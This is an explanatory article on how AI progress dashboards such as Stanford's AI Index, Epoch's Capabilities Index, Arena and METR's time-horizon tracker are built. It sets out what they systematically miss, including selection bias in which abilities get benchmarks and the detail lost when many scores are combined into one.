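# What aggregate AI progress dashboards systematically fail to measure

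## What AI progress dashboards are and how they are made

An AI progress dashboard is a recurring public report, index or leaderboard that summarises how capable AI systems are, across many systems or many tests. Some are long PDFs published once a year, and others are websites updated several times a week. They mostly cover large AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most dashboards draw on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets readers compare models that have attempted the same tasks.

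A human baseline is the score people reached on the same benchmark, and it depends a good deal on who took it (specialists, students, paid crowd workers) and under what conditions. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or answers, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, warns of this particularly for MATH Level 5, a set of mathematics problems, because many models have trained on material that may overlap with it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and users reach the model through an app or a paid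 connection.

Dashboards come in four main kinds. An annual report gathers results from many places into one publication. A composite index combines scores on several benchmarks into a single number. A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's votes on their answers, and a single-measure tracker follows one quantity across models over time.

### The annual report: Stanford's AI Index

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026, is the ninth yearly edition of a survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). A small research staff writes it under a steering committee made up mostly of academics, though Anthropic and Google, whose models the report compares, each have someone on the committee. The report's nine chapters cover topics from research and development to public opinion, and outside organisations such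 as Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn and McKinsey supply data.

The second chapter, on technical performance, is the one that tracks what AI systems can do. It has seven main headings:

- Overall performance trends: models against human baselines, open- against closed-weight models, American against Chinese models, and a discussion of the weaknesses of benchmarks
- Language: understanding, generation, and specialised jobs such as retrieving documents
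- Image and video: understanding and generation
- Reasoning: general reasoning and planning
- Performance in specific domains: software, mathematics, finance and law
- AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools: computer use, web tasks, cybersecurity and others
- Robotics and autonomous motion: robot manipulation, household tasks and self-driving cars

Responsible AI has its own chapter. The staff compile the technical chapter mostly from results others have produced. For instance, the charts comparing companies and countries use ratings the staff exported in March 2026 from Arena, the voting site described below.

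### How the AI Index puts unlike tests on one chart

The technical chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* opens with a chart of eleven benchmarks between 2012 and 2025. One asks a model to classify photographs and another to fix faults in real software, so the raw scores have no common unit. The staff's solution is a division. For each benchmark and each year they take the best score any model achieved and express it as a percentage of the human baseline:

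plotted value = (best model score ÷ human baseline) × 100%

Suppose the best model of the year scores 84 on a test and people score 80. The chart shows 105%, because 84 ÷ 80 = 1.05. In the report's wording, the model performs 5% better than the human baseline, though the gap in raw scores is four points.

The division shows when models catch up with people on each test, as the staff intend, but it loses a fair amount of information. It hides the level of performance, since scores of 42 and 40 also give 105%, although both the model and the people fail more than half of the test. The highest possible ratio also differs from test to test. A perfect model can reach only about 105% on a test where people score 95, but 200% on one where they score 50. On easy tests, the ratio can understate how far models trail people. A model that scores 90 where people score 95 appears at about 95%, close to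 parity, while making twice as many mistakes. And because the staff pick the best score separately for each benchmark, the lines may not describe any one system, so eleven lines above 100% could come from eleven different models, each good at one thing.

The two readings can differ widely on OSWorld, a test of agents on ordinary computer tasks. The best agent succeeded on 66.3% of tasks, within six points of the human baseline. That baseline is therefore at most about 72%, and the plotted value, which is the agent's score as a share of the baseline, is roughly 92%, even though the agent fails about one task in three.

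The scaled figures are also often given without their label. The chapter states that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The report's opening summary specifies that this is near 100% of the human baseline, but the chapter omits those words, so a reader would take the figure for a nearly perfect score. The raw scores in the chapter's timeline of releases are about 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 77% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

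A similar mistake seems to affect the report's most quotable criticism of benchmarks, that up to 42% of the questions in a widely used one are invalid. The chart behind the claim labels its axis "Precision@50", which normally means the share of questions found to be faulty on inspection among the fifty that a screening method ranks as most suspicious. The share of faulty questions in the whole benchmark could be far lower.

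### Composite indices: one number from many tests

A composite index goes further than a shared axis by combining test results into one score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, uses a weighted average for its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 of the index has nine components in four equally weighted categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
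|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks from simulated business projects lasting several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across business apps; breaking a guardrail scores zero | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
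| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 scientific tasks at the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 questions, scored for accuracy (10%) and for not inventing answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

Artificial Analysis runs all the models itself, with the same prompting approach and settings. Other AI models do part of the grading. On AA-Briefcase, the judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models the index also ranks, so Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three to limit any bias a judge might have toward its own model family. The index's tests are mainly text and in English. It reports results for speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, and they do not affect the headline figure.

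In an example from Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The mean of those scores is 26.05, and the published total was 26.0. Raschka attributes small differences like this to rounding and to one component that Artificial Analysis freezes when it adds a model. A model that scored 26 in every category would get the same total.

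The contents of the index change often. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered; OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then led with 51. On 6 August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, with newer grading models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 63. Version 5 uses another set of tests, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones, and a score from this index is hard to interpret without its version number.

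The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, using a statistical model rather than fixed weights. The statistical model infers how hard each benchmark is from the scores of AI models that have taken several of them, and places AI models and benchmarks on one scale. Google DeepMind funded the paper that set out the method, and some of its safety researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.

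A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a general ECI score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Scores have no maximum and are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score so far, 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch refits its entire statistical model as results come in, so an AI model's score can shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to the fitting method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

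Epoch runs some of the component tests itself and takes others from independent leaderboards and from developers' own reports. Scores for the same model can differ considerably between sources. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch ran the same test sixteen times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. It attributes the gap to differences in settings, which developers often do not publish. Epoch also acknowledges that developers can report only flattering results. Its own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce that problem, since both publish results whether or not they are flattering.

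### The preference leaderboard: Arena

The company Arena, whose site was formerly called LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of using an answer key. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site shows the models' names only after the vote, and votes from people who already know which model is which don't count towards the ranking. Arena uses a statistical method for paired comparisons to turn the votes into an Arena score. The score is much like a chess player's Elo rating, in which a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one.

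On 22 November 2026, Arena's (2026) text leaderboard listed 427 models and more than nine million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model. By the usual chess convention, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a seven-point lead means winning about 51% of the votes between the two models. The 26-point gap between first and tenth place means winning about 54%. Arena describes this board as ranking models at everyday chat, which is much narrower than general capability.

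Arena does not list a model publicly until it has at least 1,000 votes. Developers can enter unreleased models under codenames, several variants at a time, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* describes how they receive the results privately. According to Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that such private testing makes comparisons less straightforward, because a company can select its best performer. Arena makes money by selling evaluations, including to the labs whose models it ranks.

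Arena adds new models to its boards almost daily, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records these additions along with changes of method. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests. Its staff found that voters in those contests favoured the answer on the left, and added a correction. Newer boards, including Agent Arena and an Alignment Index that started in October, use records of agents at work rather than votes alone.

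The AI Index compares open- and closed-weight models using Arena scores. The best closed model led the best open one by 174 points in May 2023, by 7 in August 2024 and by 49 in March 2026. Figures like these go out of date quickly in an annual publication. Claude Opus 4.6 tops the 2026 report's ranking with a score of 1,503, but in late November it ranked seventh on Arena with the same score.

### The single-measure tracker: METR's time horizon

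METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, particularly how much they can do on their own. It tracks one measure, the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task. For example, a GPT-5 agent has a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the agent's working time, which is usually much shorter.

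METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists well over a dozen updates between March 2025 and May 2026. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of them and times their work. Its staff run each model six times on each task and check the results for cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks per model, so coverage has gaps. METR asks readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had no figure for.

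By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a major update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended.

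### Who uses the dashboards

The AI Index is intended for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the public, and Epoch for researchers, practitioners and policymakers. Artificial Analysis is aimed at people choosing a model, and it also publishes indexes for them that are specific to particular professions. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes how these are built, largely by reweighting the same tests. The legal index, for instance, gives 30% of the weight to recall of statutes, doctrine and procedure and only 5% to work across business apps. Developers use Arena before a release to find out which candidate model people like best.

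METR's chart is the one used most in arguments about the future. According to Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI capabilities and risks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The article also describes researchers and businesspeople repeatedly posting the graph on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But METR explains on its own page that a time horizon of eight hours would not mean AI can automate all jobs, because the tasks are mainly technical, have clear success criteria, and require no more background than a new hire would have.

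## What it means for a dashboard to miss something

A dashboard can miss a quality in four ways, and the remedy depends on which of them is at work.

Sometimes a dashboard misses something because hardly anyone collects the data. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) notes that most widely used benchmarks test AI without human involvement, although in practice people often supervise it and correct its work. An accountant choosing a model can look up how well it answers tax questions on its own, but probably not how well accountants do with its help.

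Sometimes the data exist, but a dashboard hides them by reporting only an average or a total. PlanBench is a set of planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order or transporting packages. Corrêa and colleagues (2025) gave eight types of puzzle, 45 of each, to OpenAI's GPT-5 and to LAMA, a conventional program that searches systematically through possible moves. The results that Stanford HAI reprints add up to 205 of the 360 puzzles solved by GPT-5 and 204 by LAMA, so a table of totals would show a near tie. But GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner puzzles and LAMA only 15, while LAMA solved 34 of the Rovers puzzles and GPT-5 only 14.

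A dashboard may also show a proxy that is easier to measure than the quality itself but can change independently of it. This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, long-context tests are meant to measure how well a model uses a very long document, but a model can also score well by already knowing the answers. Yang and colleagues (2025) devised a metric that separates prior knowledge from use of the document. One model ranked seventh on raw scores but first when only its use of the document counted.

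Finally, developers may withhold some or all of their results. Reuel and colleagues (2025) found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact is often sparse and declining. Outside researchers can test for bias, but only the developer can disclose the key facts about its data, labour and training infrastructure. Selective reporting affects ability scores too. The AI Index takes some scores from companies' papers, blog posts and product releases and assumes they are accurate, although its staff acknowledge that independent tests sometimes produce lower scores.

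The PlanBench totals need only a breakdown, and long-context scores need a better test. Neither would do anything about undisclosed emissions.

### When an omission is systematic

A dashboard's omission of an ability is systematic when the reason for it is related to how well AI performs at that ability. Other gaps are accidental. For instance, METR may not yet have tested a recent model, but the missing figure could as easily be high as low.

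The effect is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose there were a complete list of abilities with a score for each, and a dashboard tracked some of them. Then:

dashboard average − true average = covariance of inclusion and performance ÷ share of abilities included

Inclusion is 1 for an ability on the dashboard and 0 for one that is not. The covariance is positive if the dashboard tends to track abilities AI is good at, negative if it tends to track those AI is bad at, and zero if inclusion is unrelated to how well AI performs. If AI scores 80 on five abilities and 40 on five others, the true average is 60. A dashboard with four of the strong abilities and one weak one averages 72, while one with one strong and four weak averages 48. Adding more tests does not correct the average if people choose them in the same way. A dashboard with fifty abilities out of a hundred, in the same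 four-to-one proportion, still averages 72.

The first reason to think real dashboards have this problem is that they can mostly include only abilities that have a standard test. Stanford HAI's comparison with human baselines covers tasks that "can be structurally evaluated", and its staff describe benchmarks for robots, for groups of AI agents and for people working with AI as underdeveloped. Physical tasks are particularly hard to test in a standard way because surroundings are unpredictable, laboratories use different hardware, and a job may have several acceptable methods.

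Dashboards already include much that is not a standard test, which weakens the claim somewhat. Arena uses visitors' votes instead of an answer key, and the AI Index counts driverless taxi rides, which reached about 450,000 a week in 2025 for the American company Waymo. But votes record only which answers visitors liked, and ride counts depend on where a company chooses to operate. So far, companies have operated mostly in places with good weather, with off-site staff who can take over.

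The next step in the argument is that researchers build and maintain tests where progress is visible and scoring is easy. Ease of scoring clearly matters. Even Humanity's Last Exam, a very demanding set of academic questions, uses multiple-choice and short-answer formats that suit automated grading. The claim about visible progress is harder to defend now than a decade ago, since many researchers look for things AI cannot do. ClockBench, for example, has 720 questions about analogue clocks, which models read badly. BEHAVIOR-1K, a robotics benchmark, was based on surveys of which household tasks people wanted help with, rather than on what robots could already do.

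If both steps hold, the abilities that dashboards track are not a fair sample of all abilities. There is direct evidence of this for paid work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. They found that agent development centres on programming, while human labour and economic value are concentrated in other kinds of work.

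One reasonable reply is that the labour market may be the wrong standard. Common sense, for example, isn't an occupation, and someone worried about AI speeding up AI research might want a dashboard to give programming extra weight. Another is that a sample need not be representative if abilities rise together. If a model that programs well also does nearly everything else well, programming tests are enough. Stanford HAI reports a counterexample. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet in March 2026 the best model on ClockBench read only 50.6% of clocks correctly, compared with about 90% for people. These two results don't show how closely abilities are linked in general, but they do mean that a dashboard's makers can't assume the link without checking it.

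### The first AI Index and its own list of gaps

The people who started the AI Index anticipated much of this. *Towards the AI Index* (Shoham, 2017) described the goal as providing a factual basis for a conversation in which even practitioners struggled to keep track of their field. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote the first edition with Raymond Perrault, Erik Brynjolfsson, Jack Clark and Calvin LeGassick.

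Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separated measures of "how much", such as conference attendance and venture capital, from measures of "how good", such as how well computers understood images or proved theorems. In a section called "What's Missing?", the team listed dialogue, planning, robotics, common sense and societal risk as gaps, and warned that the report's coverage had an optimistic bias. The ten-ability example shows how such a bias could arise. Researchers have little reason to maintain a benchmark on which scores don't improve, so a stagnant field may never get a chart, and most existing charts go up.

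The fields that had charts were also narrow. MIT Technology Review reported the advances in image classification and voice recognition that Brynjolfsson had highlighted, but added that computers trained for those tasks could do little else and could not adapt if the task changed slightly.

The 2017 report included comments from outside experts, three of which concern what it left out. Barbara Grosz of Harvard wanted attention to AI's effects on people, which performance scores cannot measure. Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia warned about relying on easily available data. This is the selection argument, and it applies to counts of papers and investments as much as to benchmarks. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford raised the more basic problem that no one knew how to measure general AI. A larger budget would help with the first two gaps, but not with deciding what a test of general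 AI should contain.

Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018), in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, asked three more experts for suggestions. One of them, Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, wrote that question-answering systems were useful but could not sustain a dialogue, and asked for measures of dialogue and common sense. She also wanted the index to track people and machines working together, perhaps by counting systems that support a human who makes the final decision. She proposed measuring causal reasoning by searching conference paper titles and counting the papers on causality. That count would be a weak proxy, because researchers could write twice as many papers about causality without any system getting better at telling a cause from a correlation.

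Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, criticised the index's count of industrial robot shipments. Many of those robots contain little or no AI, so the figure can soar without any progress in AI. He suggested tracking drones, which use AI to map their surroundings, and home robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Toby Walsh of UNSW Sydney asked for figures on government and industry investment by country, and on how far armed forces were developing and adopting AI.

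### What became of the gaps

The two main measures of dialogue, among several now available, capture different parts of it. Arena's votes show which reply people prefer, though Singh and colleagues have noted that order, length and style can sway voters without making an answer more accurate. In τ-bench, an agent chats with a user in a setting such as an airline or a shop, and must update a database and follow company rules. Success usually depends on whether the database ends up in the right state. Claude Opus 4.5 led in early 2026 with 70.2%. τ-bench largely fills the gap in measurement for conversations with a specific task. However, an agent could confuse the customer and still pass by changing the right booking, so both measures are only proxies for conversation more broadly.

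PlanBench is a proper benchmark for planning, at least for puzzles with fixed rules. Corrêa and colleagues also scrambled the descriptions to disguise each puzzle's structure without changing the underlying problem. GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152, and that of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fell from 157 to 93. A Gemini model's total fell only from 155 to 146, and LAMA's did not change. GPT-5 and R1 therefore seem to have earned some of their original points by recognising familiar wording. These tests partly fill the gap, but they don't cover planning something like a house move, where nobody writes down all the rules.

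Robotics measures are mostly stand-ins. RLBench tests short simulated tasks, such as picking up and stacking objects, and the best method succeeds 89.4% of the time. BEHAVIOR-1K tests longer household activities, and the winning team in its 2025 contest fully completed 12.4% of them, or about 26% with credit for partial progress. Stanford HAI's summary of the chapter describes this as success in 12% of "real household tasks", but these homes were simulated too. A physical kitchen might well be harder, since simulators leave out much of the mess. However, the figure covers only teams that entered the contest. Stanford HAI also still counts industrial robot installations and lists them among the areas where China leads, so Brooks's complaint still applies.

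Researchers have developed many tests of common sense since 2017, though it is disputed whether they measure it. A chapter on responsible AI covers societal risk and includes a count of documented incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The count is useful, but it depends on how much people use AI and how diligently they record incidents, as well as on how dangerous AI is, so it could rise even if AI became safer per use. Developers' reporting on safety is still patchy.

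The index now has much more on Grosz's subject, the effects on people. The 2026 edition has a chapter on medicine, which includes reports from doctors at several hospital systems that AI tools cut the time they spent writing notes by up to 83%. It also has labour-market data showing that employment among US software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% from 2024. But the evidence is uneven. In a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data, so even in medicine much of the research doesn't measure effects on people.

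Rossi's request for measures of people and machines together remains mostly unmet. Some researchers have proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together, but the widely used benchmarks still test the AI alone.

The AI Index provides part of what Walsh asked for. It compares private investment by country, reporting $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion. Stanford HAI warns that this comparison probably understates China's total, because the Chinese government also invests through its guidance funds. A reader who treats private investment as a measure of national effort will therefore probably overestimate the gap by a wide margin. None of the report's nine chapters is devoted to military use. Armed forces keep much of what they do with AI secret, so no dashboard could cover it fully.

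Wooldridge's question is still open. The "AGI" in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, stands for artificial general intelligence, but Stanford HAI describes the puzzles as a test of one specific form of abstraction and pattern inference.

### When the bias runs the other way

The 2017 team worried that their selection made AI look too good, but selection can now make it look too weak because difficulty has become a reason to include a test. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, was designed to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts, and the best model in 2024 scored under 10%. The choice of questions explained much of that low score, so it was poor evidence of how much models knew in general. Any topic they had mastered was a bad candidate for the exam. A year later the best score was 38.3%.

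Replacing tests shifts an index in the same direction. Artificial Analysis had good reason to replace its saturated tests, but an index that keeps swapping tests AI does well on for ones it does badly on will come to resemble the dashboard in the example that averaged 48. The index could then stay flat or fall while AI improves rapidly. Keeping old tests causes a similar problem once scores near the maximum, because they have little room to rise as AI improves further.

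One publication can contain both biases. It may overstate AI's abilities with a chart of short, simulated robot tasks and understate them with a set of questions that researchers wrote to defeat AI. So it makes little sense to adjust every dashboard's results up or down by the same amount. The direction of the error depends on how the publishers chose each test and why they kept it.

Dashboards also understate progress when models have abilities that nobody thought to test for. Most benchmarks for video generators score qualities such as how good the images look and how well the video follows instructions. Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, instead gave the company's Veo 3 model an image and a text prompt and asked it to solve visual problems it had no specific training for. Across more than 18,000 videos, the model showed some ability to trace the edges of objects, simulate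 buoyancy and solve mazes. Specialised systems were still better at most of the individual tasks, but Veo 3 improved on its predecessor in every task the researchers scored numerically. A leaderboard that scored only how good the videos looked would not have measured these gains.

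## What is lost when many tests become one score

The PlanBench totals did not show which puzzles each system had solved. A composite index can lose the same kind of detail across dozens of tests, and how much it loses depends on how the scores are combined. Epoch has published the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in enough detail for a reader to trace how a set of scores enters the index and see what information is lost.

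### How the ECI turns scores into capability

The index borrows from item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who sat different exams. Suppose one student gets 70% on an easy paper and another gets 50% on a hard one. Their marks alone don't show who is better, but if enough other students sat both papers, those students' marks show how much harder the second paper was. Item response theory uses such overlaps to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to AI models, treating each benchmark as if it were a single question with a percentage score. They used one equation:

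score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The left-hand side is the predicted score of model m on benchmark b. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks has a shallow slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

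Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting and 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-5's predicted score would be σ(3 × (2.65 − 2)) = σ(1.95), or about 88%, and Claude's would be σ(3 × (1.81 − 2)) = σ(−0.57), or about 36%. If the slope were 1, the predicted scores would be about 66% and 45%, so the same difference in capability would produce a much smaller difference in scores.

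In practice, researchers have only the scores and must estimate each capability, difficulty and slope from them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. They used a least-squares fit with a small penalty on extreme values. A program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted all the values to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus the penalty.

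The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the differences between them, and so every prediction, the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, an older language test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 0 means that a model can score 50% on WinoGrande, not that it has no ability.

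The live index keeps the equation but fits it differently. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which gives each quantity a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. The difficulties must now sum to zero, which replaces WinoGrande as the fixed point, and Epoch then converts the results to its published scale. The data have grown too. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports 264 scored models. Epoch generates that list from the same configuration that runs the index, so its count supersedes the 41 benchmarks that Epoch has given elsewhere.

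### Different models with the same score

Imagine two benchmarks with the same difficulty and the same slope, one in mathematics and one in office work. Model A scores 80% in mathematics and 20% in office work, while model B scores 50% in both. Because the benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, the equation has to predict the same score, p, for a model on both. For model A, least squares chooses the p that minimises

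(0.8 − p)² + (0.2 − p)²

and the answer is 0.5. For model B it is obviously 0.5 as well. Both models therefore get the same fitted capability. The newer Bayesian fit also ties them if the two benchmarks are equally noisy, because 80% and 20% are equally far from 50%.

Someone who needs a mathematician should choose A, and someone who needs an office assistant should choose B, but the index gives no reason to prefer either. It makes A look weaker than it is at mathematics and stronger than it is at office work, so the error has no single direction. (An average that penalised unevenness would put A below B.)

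Real benchmarks have different slopes, so a model's aggregate score depends on which tests it does well on. An example in Epoch's *Methodology* gives WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model needs about 35 extra ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If one model scored 80% on ARC-AGI and 20% on WeirdML, and another did the reverse, both would average 50%, but a least-squares fit to each model's two results would put the first at about 148.4 and the second at about 142.4. That six-point gap is nearly a third of the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

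Artificial Analysis publishes the weights in its index, so readers can dispute them. The ECI has no such list. Its weights come from the fit and differ between models, because the curve is nearly flat close to 0% and 100%, where scores have little influence on the estimate. The choice of benchmarks also acts as a hidden weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information. Epoch prevents this for the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by using only the newer score when a model has both. But Epoch describes no such rule for ARC-AGI and OSWorld, which each have two versions on its list.

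The residuals, the differences between models' actual scores and those the equation predicts, still contain what the index leaves out. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers called this weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different things, and it covers only a few models on two benchmarks. But the coding result has held up. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than their general ECI would suggest. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were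 both within a point of their general scores.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Its main remedy is a set of separate indices. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that, for the mathematics and software versions, Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the relevant benchmarks alone. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 is better at mathematics than at the rest of the tests. These indices would distinguish A from B, but they would not show whether AI in general is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch rescales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

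### The case for a single number

Most models seem to be closer to B than to A. If most were like A, a single figure would be nearly useless. Epoch AI measured how far pairs of benchmarks agree using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One sentence on Epoch's page swaps the last two figures, but only this order fits its conclusion that agreement across categories is nearly as high as within them.) So a model's rank in coding is a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics.

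The index also predicted a measure from outside its own data fairly well. METR has published time horizons for some models, meaning the length of task a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of these models to estimate how capability relates to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the relationship on the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Their formula for the time horizon, exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the capability score, gives about three hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's own estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

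Individual benchmarks mostly predicted the time horizon less well. Eighteen had enough models in common with METR's data for a comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, which makes a high R² much easier to get. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average each time. That is surprising for a software test, since most of METR's tasks are also technical, and it is a good reason to combine benchmarks. However, nobody can repeat the check cleanly on the live index, because METR's time horizons are now one of its inputs.

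The main trend doesn't depend on any particular benchmark. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 capability units a year. When they repeated the calculation 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also looked for signs that developers were inflating the index by preparing for well-known tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading companies had published results than on other benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the average pace. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and could easily have missed a modest effect.

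### How much of the agreement comes from a shared rise

Newer models, and models trained with more computing power, tend to be better at almost everything. This alone can produce high correlations. Suppose two abilities each improve by one unit a year, but are completely unrelated among models released at the same time, with a variance of 1 for each ability. The correlation between them across all models is then:

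variance due to release date ÷ (variance due to release date + 1)

If the models' release dates are spread evenly over six years, the variance due to date is 3 and the correlation is 0.75. If they are spread over one year, that variance is one-twelfth and the correlation is about 0.08. The correlation falls in this invented case only because someone chose to compare a narrower range of models, with no change in the abilities themselves.

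Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. The METR results it uses run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. The Fiction.liveBench results, by contrast, cover only models released since December 2024, and some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. The R² of 0.85 for time horizons must partly reflect the shared rise, but so must the results for the individual benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks did worse than the ECI, so its advantage over them still counts in its favour.

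The shared rise dominates the data, which is hardly a flaw when the index is used to compare the models of 2023 with those of 2026, since that rise is what the comparison is meant to measure. But someone choosing between two models released in the same month needs to know how closely abilities correlate among models of the same age, and Epoch's medians don't show that.

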